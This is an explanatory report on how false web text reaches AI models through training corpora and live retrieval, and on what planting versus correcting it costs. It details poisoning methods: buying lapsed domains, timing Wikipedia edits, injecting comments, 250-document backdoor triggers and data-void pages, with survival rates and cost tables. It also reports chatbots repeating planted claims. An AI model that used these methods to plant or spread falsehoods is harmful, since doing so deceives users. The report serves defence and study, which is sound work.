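# Who pays to correct falsehoods in the public text that AI systems learn from

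## What has to happen before a false sentence becomes something an AI system says?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models. A model learns to predict from an enormous body of text, called its training corpus, and the first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Most of a typical pretraining corpus consists of ordinary web pages, such as news reports, shop listings, forum threads, blogs and comments.

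Almost anyone can add to the web, and few people earn a living correcting it. Some of its text is false, and a model that has learned to predict a false sentence may later produce it for a user who can't tell where it came from. The accuracy of AI answers therefore depends partly on corrections that Wikipedia volunteers, fact-checkers and site owners make for other reasons, often without pay. Whether they can keep up depends on how much time and money it takes to correct a falsehood compared with publishing one, and on who pays. Both amounts depend on the stages a false sentence must pass through before an AI system repeats it.

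### From a web page to a model

In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article that promoted a Kremlin falsehood about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) released in April 2026, traces the article into an AI model. It also covers propaganda that did not get that far.

The next step after publication is the web crawl, an automated copy of many pages taken at one time. Common Crawl, a foundation, owns the main public archive of these copies and releases a new one roughly every month. The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. The August crawl ran for two weeks and collected 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, about a third of its total, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The crawler copied the RT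 article at least 17 times in 2023.

Next, the people building a corpus reduce each captured page to plain text, discarding menus, adverts and code. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distributes disguised state media, mostly failed at this step. Its pages load their text through a script in the reader's browser, but the crawler does not run scripts, so the archived pages lack that text. Paid press releases on the same domains needed no script, and at least one reached a model nearly verbatim.

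Then comes filtering, which many developers keep to themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the counts for web pages at each step:

| Step | Documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Pages from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rule filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
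| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used at least once in pretraining | 3.15 billion |

The rule filters drop pages that come from known spam or adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, or aren't in English. The losses in the next rows are mostly duplicates. One copy of each text stays, so these losses reduce its chances less than a reader might infer from the numbers. Engineers then use a topic label and a quality score to pick about a third of the remaining distinct documents for training.

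That score comes from a quality filter, a program that sorts pages mostly by style and form. The institute's engineers trained theirs with chatbot conversations and plain-language answers from a question-and-answer forum as examples of good text, and a sample of general web pages as examples of bad text. The filter then scores every page by which group it resembles. Nobody checks whether a page is true during this procedure, so a fluent, well-organised false explanation should score well because it looks like the good examples.

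Other pipelines don't filter for falsehood either. *FLUX* (2026) divides undesirable web data into noise and "semantically weak content", with no category for falsehood. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses an extra model to look for prohibited material, not false material. Filters also judge whole documents, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), so a false sentence on a respectable page gets through with the rest of the page.

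During training, the model predicts each next word in the corpus, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of internal numbers, to make the actual next word a little more likely. The finished model consists of these weights. It doesn't store the pages themselves, though it can memorise passages.

Finally, the model has to repeat the falsehood. DFRLab gave the opening of the RT article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and the model completed the rest almost word for word. This is good evidence that Meta trained on the text, but weaker evidence of how a chatbot would answer a neutral question about Ukraine. A base model only continues text and has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

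The same test found nothing for "Reliable Russian News", a site from Russia's long-running Doppelgänger operation, even though the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this to show that a page can be in the archive but never reach the model. That may well be right, but the test can't distinguish pages that Meta discarded from pages that the model was trained on but did not memorise.

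Graf and colleagues turn the first part of this journey into arithmetic. The chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a finished corpus, its inclusion probability, is a product:

inclusion probability = P(someone can place it) × P(the crawl and extraction capture it, once placed) × P(the filters keep it, once captured)

One small factor makes the whole product small, and the estimate for comments that a bot leaves under web pages is about 0.13%. The AI system also has to repeat the false sentence in an answer, a step the formula doesn't include.

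### The shorter route, through live search

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up live web pages when a user asks a question and give the model the text they find along with the question. This text reaches the model without going through the corpus.

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent about 20 minutes making a page on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He put himself first and cited a nonexistent South Dakota championship. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to his original article, which the Namibian Sun reprinted, and some of the other chatbots' answers mentioned that the page might be a joke.

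It helped that no one else was writing about Germain's subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* cites Google's search-trend chart for the topic, which is a flat line. Such a question is a data void, meaning that so little reliable text exists about it that whatever somebody publishes dominates the answers. We can't infer much from Germain's result about questions that thousands of good pages cover, and he expects chatbots to do well on those.

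How a correction takes effect depends on whether a chatbot retrieves the false page or was trained on it. If it retrieves the page, the page's owner can edit it or the chatbot's operator can block the site, and answers can change as soon as the search system picks up the change. If the model was trained on the page, editing the page leaves the weights unchanged, and the correction has to get into a later crawl, a later corpus and a later model. DFRLab goes further and calls a full retrain the only fix.

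A correction can take a long time to reach the training data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, from April 2026, uses fairly recent crawls, up to October 2025. But the dedicated Wikipedia copy in *Olmo 3* dates from March 2023, more than two and a half years before the report, so it still contains an error that an editor fixed in April 2023. New corpora can also include old versions of pages, as *CuraWeb* (2026) does with crawls from 2013 to 2024.

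With retrieval, publishing a correction may reinforce the false claim. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, invented a rival contest to try to take Germain's title, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain guesses that his BBC article had strengthened the original claim by repeating it, even though the article said the claim was false.

### Lies, filler and honest mistakes

The RT article is a planted falsehood, meaning that somebody wanted people to believe it. Planting falsehoods to change what a model does or says is called data poisoning. DFRLab thinks this is almost certainly the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. But a lie written for human readers enters a corpus just as easily, and the filters have no information about why it was written.

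Commercial filler comes from people who want traffic or sales and don't much care whether the text is true. For example, a company publishes a list of the ten best products of some type and puts its own at the top. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases when a user asked for the best of something. Some of these lists may be accurate, which makes them hard to police.

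False sentences can come from honest mistakes. In the 1950s a journal printed articles in two columns, and decades later scanning software read across the gap and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy", naming a technique that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, described how the phrase had surfaced in modern articles and how the software engineer Alexander Magazinov had guessed that the scan was its source. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) adds that the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a small error could turn scanning electron microscopy, a real technique, into the false one.

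They then gave several models snippets of the old papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, did not produce the phrase. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They compared public information about the models' training data and concluded that the Common Crawl archive had most likely carried the phrase into the models. Magazinov suspected that a network of fraudulent authors had spread the phrase by copying machine-written text. Still, nobody had to intend the error for it to reach scientists, then models, then the models' users.

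The origin of an error affects what correction can achieve. Someone who planted a lie can plant it again after it is removed. A publisher of filler will repost it for as long as the page earns money. Someone who made an honest mistake will often fix it when told, so the hard part is noticing the mistake and finding the copies.

### The cost ratio

People who correct errors for a living tend to feel that they are losing. The best-known version of this complaint comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that his opponents could state a half-truth in very few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to answer it.

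"Brandolini's law" is an aphorism that Brandolini did not base on any measurement, and Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls it a general observation that is sometimes wrong. Individual cases differ widely from his factor of ten in both directions. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that took 15 minutes to make, which is a factor of almost 100 assuming eight-hour days. A wrong date that anyone can check on a calendar takes about as much effort to refute as to assert.

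The aphorism also understates the effort needed on both sides. Most attempts to plant a falsehood fail somewhere along the way, so producing a falsehood takes less effort than producing one that lasts. Refuting it also takes more than convincing a reader, because that alone doesn't change a corpus or a model.

Let c be the price of one attempt to plant a falsehood and s the chance that the attempt survives, which on the training route means that the text gets into the corpus. On average a planter needs 1/s attempts for each success, so one surviving falsehood costs c/s. Correcting it costs the sum of finding it, verifying the facts, settling disagreement and updating the copies. The cost ratio is the second figure divided by the first:

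cost ratio = (finding + verifying + settling + updating) ÷ (c/s)

Finding a false sentence includes reading all the true ones around it. Verifying means establishing what is true. Settling disagreement means getting the people who control the text to accept the verdict, which can be slow even when the facts are plain. The publisher Elsevier, for example, tried to justify "vegetative electron microscopy" before it issued a correction. Updating means correcting every copy, and crude methods can also remove accurate text. Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword filter could purge the phrase from a corpus, but would also remove their article explaining the mistake.

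The numbers in this example are invented. A bot posts a false claim for 10 cents, and one post in 100 survives, so each surviving falsehood costs $10. Finding it costs $15, verifying it $20, settling the disagreement $10 and updating the copies $5. The correction costs $50, so the ratio of correction cost to falsehood cost is 5.

Now suppose a better filter cuts survival to one post in 1,000, so the planter has to pay $100. The filter also makes the remaining falsehoods harder to find, which raises the cost of correcting them. Say the $15 for finding a false sentence came from a checker spending 1.5 cents on each sentence when one in 1,000 was false. If the filter leaves one false sentence in 10,000, finding it costs $150 and the whole correction costs $185. The ratio of correction cost to planting cost is then 1.85, which is still a large improvement, but much smaller than if finding still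 cost $15 and the ratio fell to 0.5.

The ratio doesn't measure harm, so a lie about vaccines and a lie about hot dogs can have the same ratio. It is also of little use for honest mistakes, because nobody paid to plant them and only the cost of correction matters.

### When a way of correcting scales

A cost ratio describes costs at one moment. Because the volume of text keeps growing, it also matters how the cost per correction changes as the work increases. A way of correcting falsehoods scales if its capacity grows as fast as the supply of falsehoods without raising the cost per correction.

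Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group corrects 100 falsehoods a day at $50 each, and the supply of falsehoods grows to 1,000 a day. The group's method scales if it can correct 1,000 a day for no more than $50 each. It doesn't scale if the group can still correct only 100 a day, however cheaply, or if it reaches 1,000 only by paying $200 each, perhaps because later recruits, unlike the first volunteers, want wages. Even a method that scales may be unaffordable, because at $50 per correction somebody has to find $50,000 a day instead of $5,000.

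*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a paper on answering misinformation with more speech, argues that corrections have to match falsehoods in speed as well as number. A correction has to appear before too many people have seen the claim if it is meant for readers, and before the page is crawled if it is meant for a training corpus. If an editor fixes a page the day after a crawler visits, later readers see the correction, but the copy from that crawl keeps the error.

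## What does it cost to plant a falsehood in training text?

The planter's half of the cost ratio is c/s, the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it survives. Most of the figures for it come from security researchers who studied whether an attacker could afford to tamper with a corpus. They mostly simulated the tampering to avoid harming real readers. Simulations are good for measuring how often planted text survives a filter, but they give poor estimates of what an attempt costs when site owners fight back.

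### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images for training image models. The publishers of these collections distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. When a site owner lets a domain name lapse, whoever buys it decides which images later users receive.

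In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures, at roughly 0.15 cents each. Anyone who downloaded the collection after the domain purchase would almost certainly have received the altered pictures, because their software didn't check whether a picture had changed. The team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests. They served no pictures, but over six months they could have tampered with more than 800 downloads. They also trained a model on LAION-400M with 1,000 pictures replaced, and it mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They checked two of the collections for signs that somebody had already tampered with them this way and found none.

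Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers undo most vandalism soon after it appears, but a false edit that is still on the page when the snapshot program copies it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edits and estimated that a vandal who made changes just before pages were copied could get 6.5% of them into an English snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because small Wikipedias are copied on a more regular schedule.

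*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but acknowledges that edit limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale. It is safer to read the figure as the share of well-timed edits that survive. At that rate, a vandal needs about 15 edits for each success, and almost anybody can make that many.

The defences they proposed are cheap too, though one also discards harmless pictures. The publisher of an image collection can attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to each entry so that users can discard any picture that has changed. Six collections have adopted this. But honest site owners also resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would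 discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

For Wikipedia, they suggested copying the articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from a vandal who can't keep a false edit in place. The alternative is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the volunteers' repairs before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, so the snapshot would contain a fifth as many bad edits. The delay adds very little cost because the volunteers do the work anyway, but it doesn't help with a false edit that nobody notices for a month.

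### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 model, so Graf and colleagues looked for a way to plant text across the rest of the web and chose the comments that readers leave under articles and blog posts. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl to see how many had comments. Then, in their own copies of pages with comments, they replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words and ran the altered pages through the software that prepares text for Dolma 3.

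| Stage | Share that gets through |
| --- | --- |
| The crawled page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The three filter rates multiply to 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues correctly point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than Wikipedia has in Dolma 3, but a planter would reach that share only by trying every page in the archive.

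Suppose a planter wants only 250 documents in the finished corpus. At a success rate of 0.13%, that takes about 190,000 attempts. Each attempt means trying one page, and 96.6% of the pages have no comments, so only about 6,500 attempts end with a posted comment. Graf and colleagues consider this well within the reach of automated commenting. They give no price, but at a hypothetical one cent per attempt, the planter would pay about $1,900, or $7.70 for each document that survives.

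The real price is probably higher. The simulation left out spam protection, and the team tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, with its default settings. In a larger count of pages with comments, fewer than a quarter let people post without an account. If a bot could use only those pages, and they survived at the same rates as the others, the inclusion probability would drop to about 0.03%. Planting the 250 documents would then take about 820,000 attempts and cost $8,200. Site owners who require accounts to keep out ordinary spam may therefore have quadrupled the cost of planting a falsehood.

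Their decisions are also fairly easy to influence, because 85% of the pages with comments run on WordPress. A stricter default in WordPress could do more than thousands of separate decisions. Developers could also act, for instance by stripping out comments before training or distrusting pages with open forms, but they would lose some honest text either way.

Better writing doesn't seem to help false comments get past the filters much. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword false comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, and the share that passed did not rise significantly. Ordinary comments did only slightly better than planted ones, with 7.2% passing against 5.5%. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters score whole pages, so the surrounding article probably matters more than the comment.

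### Advertisements, mazes and rewritten text

Ad networks openly sell space on other people's pages, but the ads don't seem to end up in the text that Common Crawl collects. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in the crawl and found no text ads. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl doesn't run the scripts that fill them. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does, most of the ads appeared, but about three-quarters of the slots were frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. Since s is at or near zero, c/s has no useful upper limit, however cheap the ad.

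Some evidence also comes from text that people actually put on the web. Some site owners who object to AI training use a tool called Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for these pages in FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. Two crawls had captured 36 of the pages, and one of those pages was among the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. It contained phrases such as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and the language filter classified it as English with a confidence score of 98.5%.

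One surviving page in 36 is about 3%, not far from the 5.5% that Graf and colleagues found for filtering. But the filters differ, and one page is too few to establish a rate. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also tested code from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies flawed material for AI crawlers to collect. A set of filters for training code let through 93.6% of it, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the code it sampled.

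In a newer step in data preparation, some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed the filters. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, whereas claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%, because the rewriting model removes odd-looking text and a false claim in plain English doesn't look odd. Rewriting every page would thus raise the number of attempts needed to plant a claim in 250 documents by about half, from 190,000 to roughly 290,000. Planting random characters in the same number of documents would take about 16 million attempts.

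### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

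Earlier researchers assumed that a planter must supply a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. If the planter needs a fixed number of documents instead, the cost doesn't rise when developers train on more text, and a bigger corpus offers more places to plant. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, though further training on clean text slowly weakened that effect.

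None of this shows that 250 documents can make a model state a falsehood as fact. A trigger can be a phrase that occurs nowhere else, so no other text teaches the model a different response to it, whereas a false claim about a vaccine has to compete with everything else the corpus contains about that vaccine. Souly and colleagues also stopped before the training that turns a model into an assistant, and they leave open whether the behaviour would survive it.

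The 190,000 attempts are probably too few even to plant a trigger. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or well over a thousand words. A 37-word comment under somebody else's article contains much less poisoned text.

Changing a belief appears to take more text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that it usually takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents per false fact, while *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a partial effect from 100. Both figures are for documents written for the purpose. The next table applies the 0.13% inclusion probability and the invented price of one cent to these numbers.

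| Documents that must survive | Attempts | Cost at one cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 770 | $7.70 |
| 100 (partial belief) | 77,000 | $770 |
| 250 (gibberish after a trigger) | 190,000 | $1,900 |
| 2,000 (belief, low end) | 1.5 million | $15,000 |
| 10,000 (belief, high end) | 7.7 million | $77,000 |

A company or a government could pay any of these sums, and a lone prankster could pay the smaller ones. Making 7.7 million attempts may be harder than paying for them, since spam filters and moderators would have far more chances to catch them. A group with its own sites, like the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, doesn't have to post through other sites' comment forms, but its pages still have to be crawled and get through the filters.

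Graf and colleagues also tested whether comments change a model's preferences. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included invented praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Then they measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the praised company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Without planted text, the largest model did so 52.5% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when one token in 1,000 came from the planted praise, and to 63.7% when one in 100,000 did.

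The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the smallest of these doses, one token in 100,000, comes to roughly half a million tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test. That dose is the bottom row of the table, although a smaller, untested one might also have worked.

Most of the effect then disappeared during instruction tuning, the part of that later training done on example conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the heaviest dose. The largest kept under 15%, and favoured the praised company only 2.6 percentage points more often than a model with no planted text. When the planted comments had no question-and-answer labels, the largest model kept no measurable shift.

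This is the paper's best news for developers, and it may well apply to commercial models, which are far larger. But the trend is based on five small models, one tuning recipe and preferences between famous companies, which the rest of the corpus covers extensively. An error that no other text contradicts may be much more persistent than a brand preference, as "vegetative electron microscopy" was.

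### Two cheap demonstrations

In 2026 the press reported two cases of someone getting a falsehood into chatbots' answers with a few pages of text. One was Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, which chatbots repeated too soon after he published it for training to be the explanation. A second page of his, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, shows that an AI system can pick up a falsehood by retrieving a page when it answers. While interviewing him for Scientific American, Kendra Pierre-Louis typed the subject into Google, and the AI summary brought up his website and named two officers he had invented.

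At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the 20 minutes Germain spent on the ranking cost $10, about the same as a single surviving comment in the table. He got the answer he wanted, whereas one planted comment probably does nothing by itself. In a data void, targeting retrieval is therefore much cheaper than targeting training text, but the effect is less durable because the page has to stay online and keep its place in the search results.

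In the other case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania", which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who looked at screens. In the spring of 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. The preprints listed a lead author whose surname means "loser", thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the papers were made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by that April Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini explained its cause.

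Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how training data shapes a model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes Common Crawl as the starting point, though she also mentions chatbots' live internet access. The dates suggest that the first answers came from live retrieval rather than training, because they appeared within weeks of the earliest blog post in March 2024, which is very little time for a page to reach a finished model.

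It is harder to tell whether answers from 2025 came from training text or from web search. By then ChatGPT would suggest bixonimania to a user with the right symptoms, usually after ruling out more likely conditions, and the name could have been in newer models' training text. Asking the same models with web search turned off would help to show which source was responsible.

Osmanovic Thunström says she made little effort and ran no mass campaign. Other people then added more false text at no cost to her. Researchers who had evidently not read the preprints cited one in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she thinks made it look more real to the chatbots. The journal retracted their article in March 2026, two years after the first blog post.

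## Who produces false text in bulk, and what do they earn from it?

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström planted falsehoods to make a point, not to sell anything. People who publish false text in bulk usually want a return. Spammers want money from advertisers or customers, propaganda networks want political influence, and paper mills, which sell fake science, want fees from the supposed authors. What would stop each group depends on the return it wants.

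### How search spam pays

Search spam consists of pages made to rank in search engines, not to inform readers. The publisher starts with cheap text, which used to come from low-paid writers or copying and can now come from a language model. Text alone doesn't rank, because search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality. So the publisher buys links, or buys an expired domain that other sites still link to and puts the pages there. Once a page ranks well, the publisher earns money when an advertisement loads or when a visitor buys something from a shop that pays for referrals.

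Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page costs one cent to write and advertisers pay $5 per 1,000 views, or half a cent per view. The page breaks even after two views. If the publisher also buys an expired domain for $1,000 and puts 10,000 such pages on it, each page costs 11 cents and needs 22 views to break even. Ten of those 11 cents pay for the domain's reputation with search engines. The publisher can replace a page that a search engine removes for one cent. But if the search engine stops treating the domain as reputable, the publisher loses the $1,100 spent on the domain and its pages.

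Real figures on returns are scarce, and the best ones come from email spam. In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of its pharmacy emails to lead to their own copy of the shop. Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something.

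The 28 orders brought in about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million at the time, so a shop that paid the going rate would have lost money. The trade made sense only for someone who already controlled the hijacked computers. In *Spamalytics*, Buytaert repeats the researchers' estimate that a big network could still take in more than $3.5 million a year, but the estimate is rough because it rests on only 28 sales.

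The modern counterpart is the AI content farm, a site with a bland name, such as Times Business News, that doesn't tell readers its articles are machine-written. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 of them by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports that these sites publish in 16 languages and typically post dozens of articles a day. Even at two dozen each, the 3,006 sites would publish about 72,000 articles a day.

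Many of these sites depend on programmatic advertising for income. Software places the ads automatically, often without regard to what a site publishes. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to drop its sponsorship over the halftime performer. The article carried ads from companies including Expedia, AT&T and YouTube. NewsGuard had earlier found 141 big brands advertising on such sites within two months.

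NewsGuard sells its list of sites to advertisers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. But its analysts remove false alarms by hand, and its count covers only sites that look like news. The total number of machine-written sites is probably much higher.

### Removing pages or cutting off the money

Search engines fight spam mostly by demoting or removing pages. In March 2024 Google extended its rules to cover text that publishers mass-produce to manipulate rankings and expired domains that they buy for the sites' past reputation. That April it said users were seeing 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results. Google doesn't publish what this work costs per page. Honest site owners also bear some of the cost when a filter wrongly demotes their pages.

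Removing pages protects readers but costs spammers little. Around 2010, researchers who studied the spam business from end to end found that a new domain could cost less than a dollar in bulk and hosting as little as $30 a month. A bank willing to process card payments for counterfeit pills was much harder to replace. The researchers bought goods from the advertised shops and found that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods in their spam sample.

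Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and some providers held back part of the seller's money in case of trouble. When the researchers placed more orders four months later, many sellers had changed banks, but nearly all of those had moved to another on the same short list. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that one bank's parent company had stopped working with the customer involved. It also warned that closing the banks would not end spam, partly because much of it doesn't directly sell goods.

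Without buyers, these campaigns would make no economic sense, which is the reason McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues give in *Priceless* for going after payments. Google (2015) listed the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes. It had also made fake Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying what criminals needed to register them in bulk. The higher account price raises c, the price of an attempt in the cost ratio, for every later falsehood that depends on a fake account, whereas removing one page affects only that page.

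Advertisers are in the same position with content farms as the banks were in. NewsGuard feeds its list into the software that brands use to bid for ad space, so that they can refuse to bid on these sites. Its announcement contains no evidence that content farms have lost income as a result. The method also wouldn't do much about the 358 content farms that NewsGuard has linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, because their owners don't need the advertising money.

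### Text written for chatbots to quote

A search engine sends people to a page, where they see the page's advertisements. A chatbot often gives them the answer directly, in which case the page's owner earns nothing from advertising. But a company still profits if the chatbot recommends its product, so marketers now write pages for chatbots to quote, a practice they call generative engine optimisation. The self-serving lists of best products that Germain described are a simple example of this practice.

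Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, collected 15 features of a page that might affect whether chatbots quote it and found that five make quoting more likely: correct technical terms, a summary near the top, citations in the text, statistics and safety advice. Earlier researchers had found that adding citations to a page that ranked fifth in the search results could more than double its presence in chatbot answers. The five features are mostly those of good writing, so a chatbot operator who penalised them would also hide careful pages. The older trick of stuffing a page with keywords was easier to penalise without doing this, because it looked like spam.

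Guerra and colleagues then constructed 56 data voids, published a single page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of those answers warned the user about it. Sceptically worded questions helped slightly.

Where they put the page mattered more. The rate was 42.3% on established domains or new ones that they had submitted to search engines themselves, and much lower on new domains that they left for search engines to discover. So although the text is nearly free, a domain's standing still costs money, as it does in search spam.

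The 31% applies only to people who already use the planted words. In the paper's example, somebody invents a supplement called Ulvexa, praises it in a parents' forum and waits for parents to ask a chatbot whether it is safe. Getting the name in front of the parents is a separate job that may well cost more than planting the praise, and the experiment treated it as already done.

### The Pravda network

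The Pravda network copies claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators onto sites that look like local or topical news outlets, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that the network is run by TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted 150 sites and cited an estimate of 3.6 million articles for 2024. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) gives figures of nearly 300 sites and 6.3 million articles for 2025.

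Hardly anyone reads these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, against an estimated 14.4 million for RT, and the network's accounts on X had 23 followers on average. Advertising can't be paying for the network. NewsGuard infers that it publishes for search engines and AI systems rather than for human readers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) mention another possible motive in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. If this campaign does the same, its operators may earn their money by reporting millions of articles to a sponsor, whether or not any chatbot repeats them. Better filters would then do little to discourage the operators.

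Producing this kind of text takes little attention. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of 84 AI-written propaganda sites, found that 50 of them had published articles still containing instructions to the language model. It reproduces one article with a checklist that included the item "Talk About Putin Positively", followed by the phrases the model had used to do so.

Marchl and colleagues counted 115 false claims repeated across the network's 6.3 million articles. The Radio-Canada journalist Jeff Yates needed three days for his COVID-19 video. At three days per claim, one person could check all 115 in about a year and a half. Mass copying leaves more pages to update when a claim is corrected, but it adds almost nothing to the work of establishing the facts.

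A developer can also exclude the copies in bulk by blocking whole domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes removing EU-sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network's, from the training corpus. The model's developers knew of no earlier model that had done this. But the network keeps adding domains, so somebody has to keep the blocklist current.

### A third of answers, or a twentieth?

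In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of 5% in their own test that April.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
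| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The chatbots linked to the network at fairly similar rates in the two audits, but they endorsed what they found at very different rates. Several differences in the audits' designs contribute to that gap.

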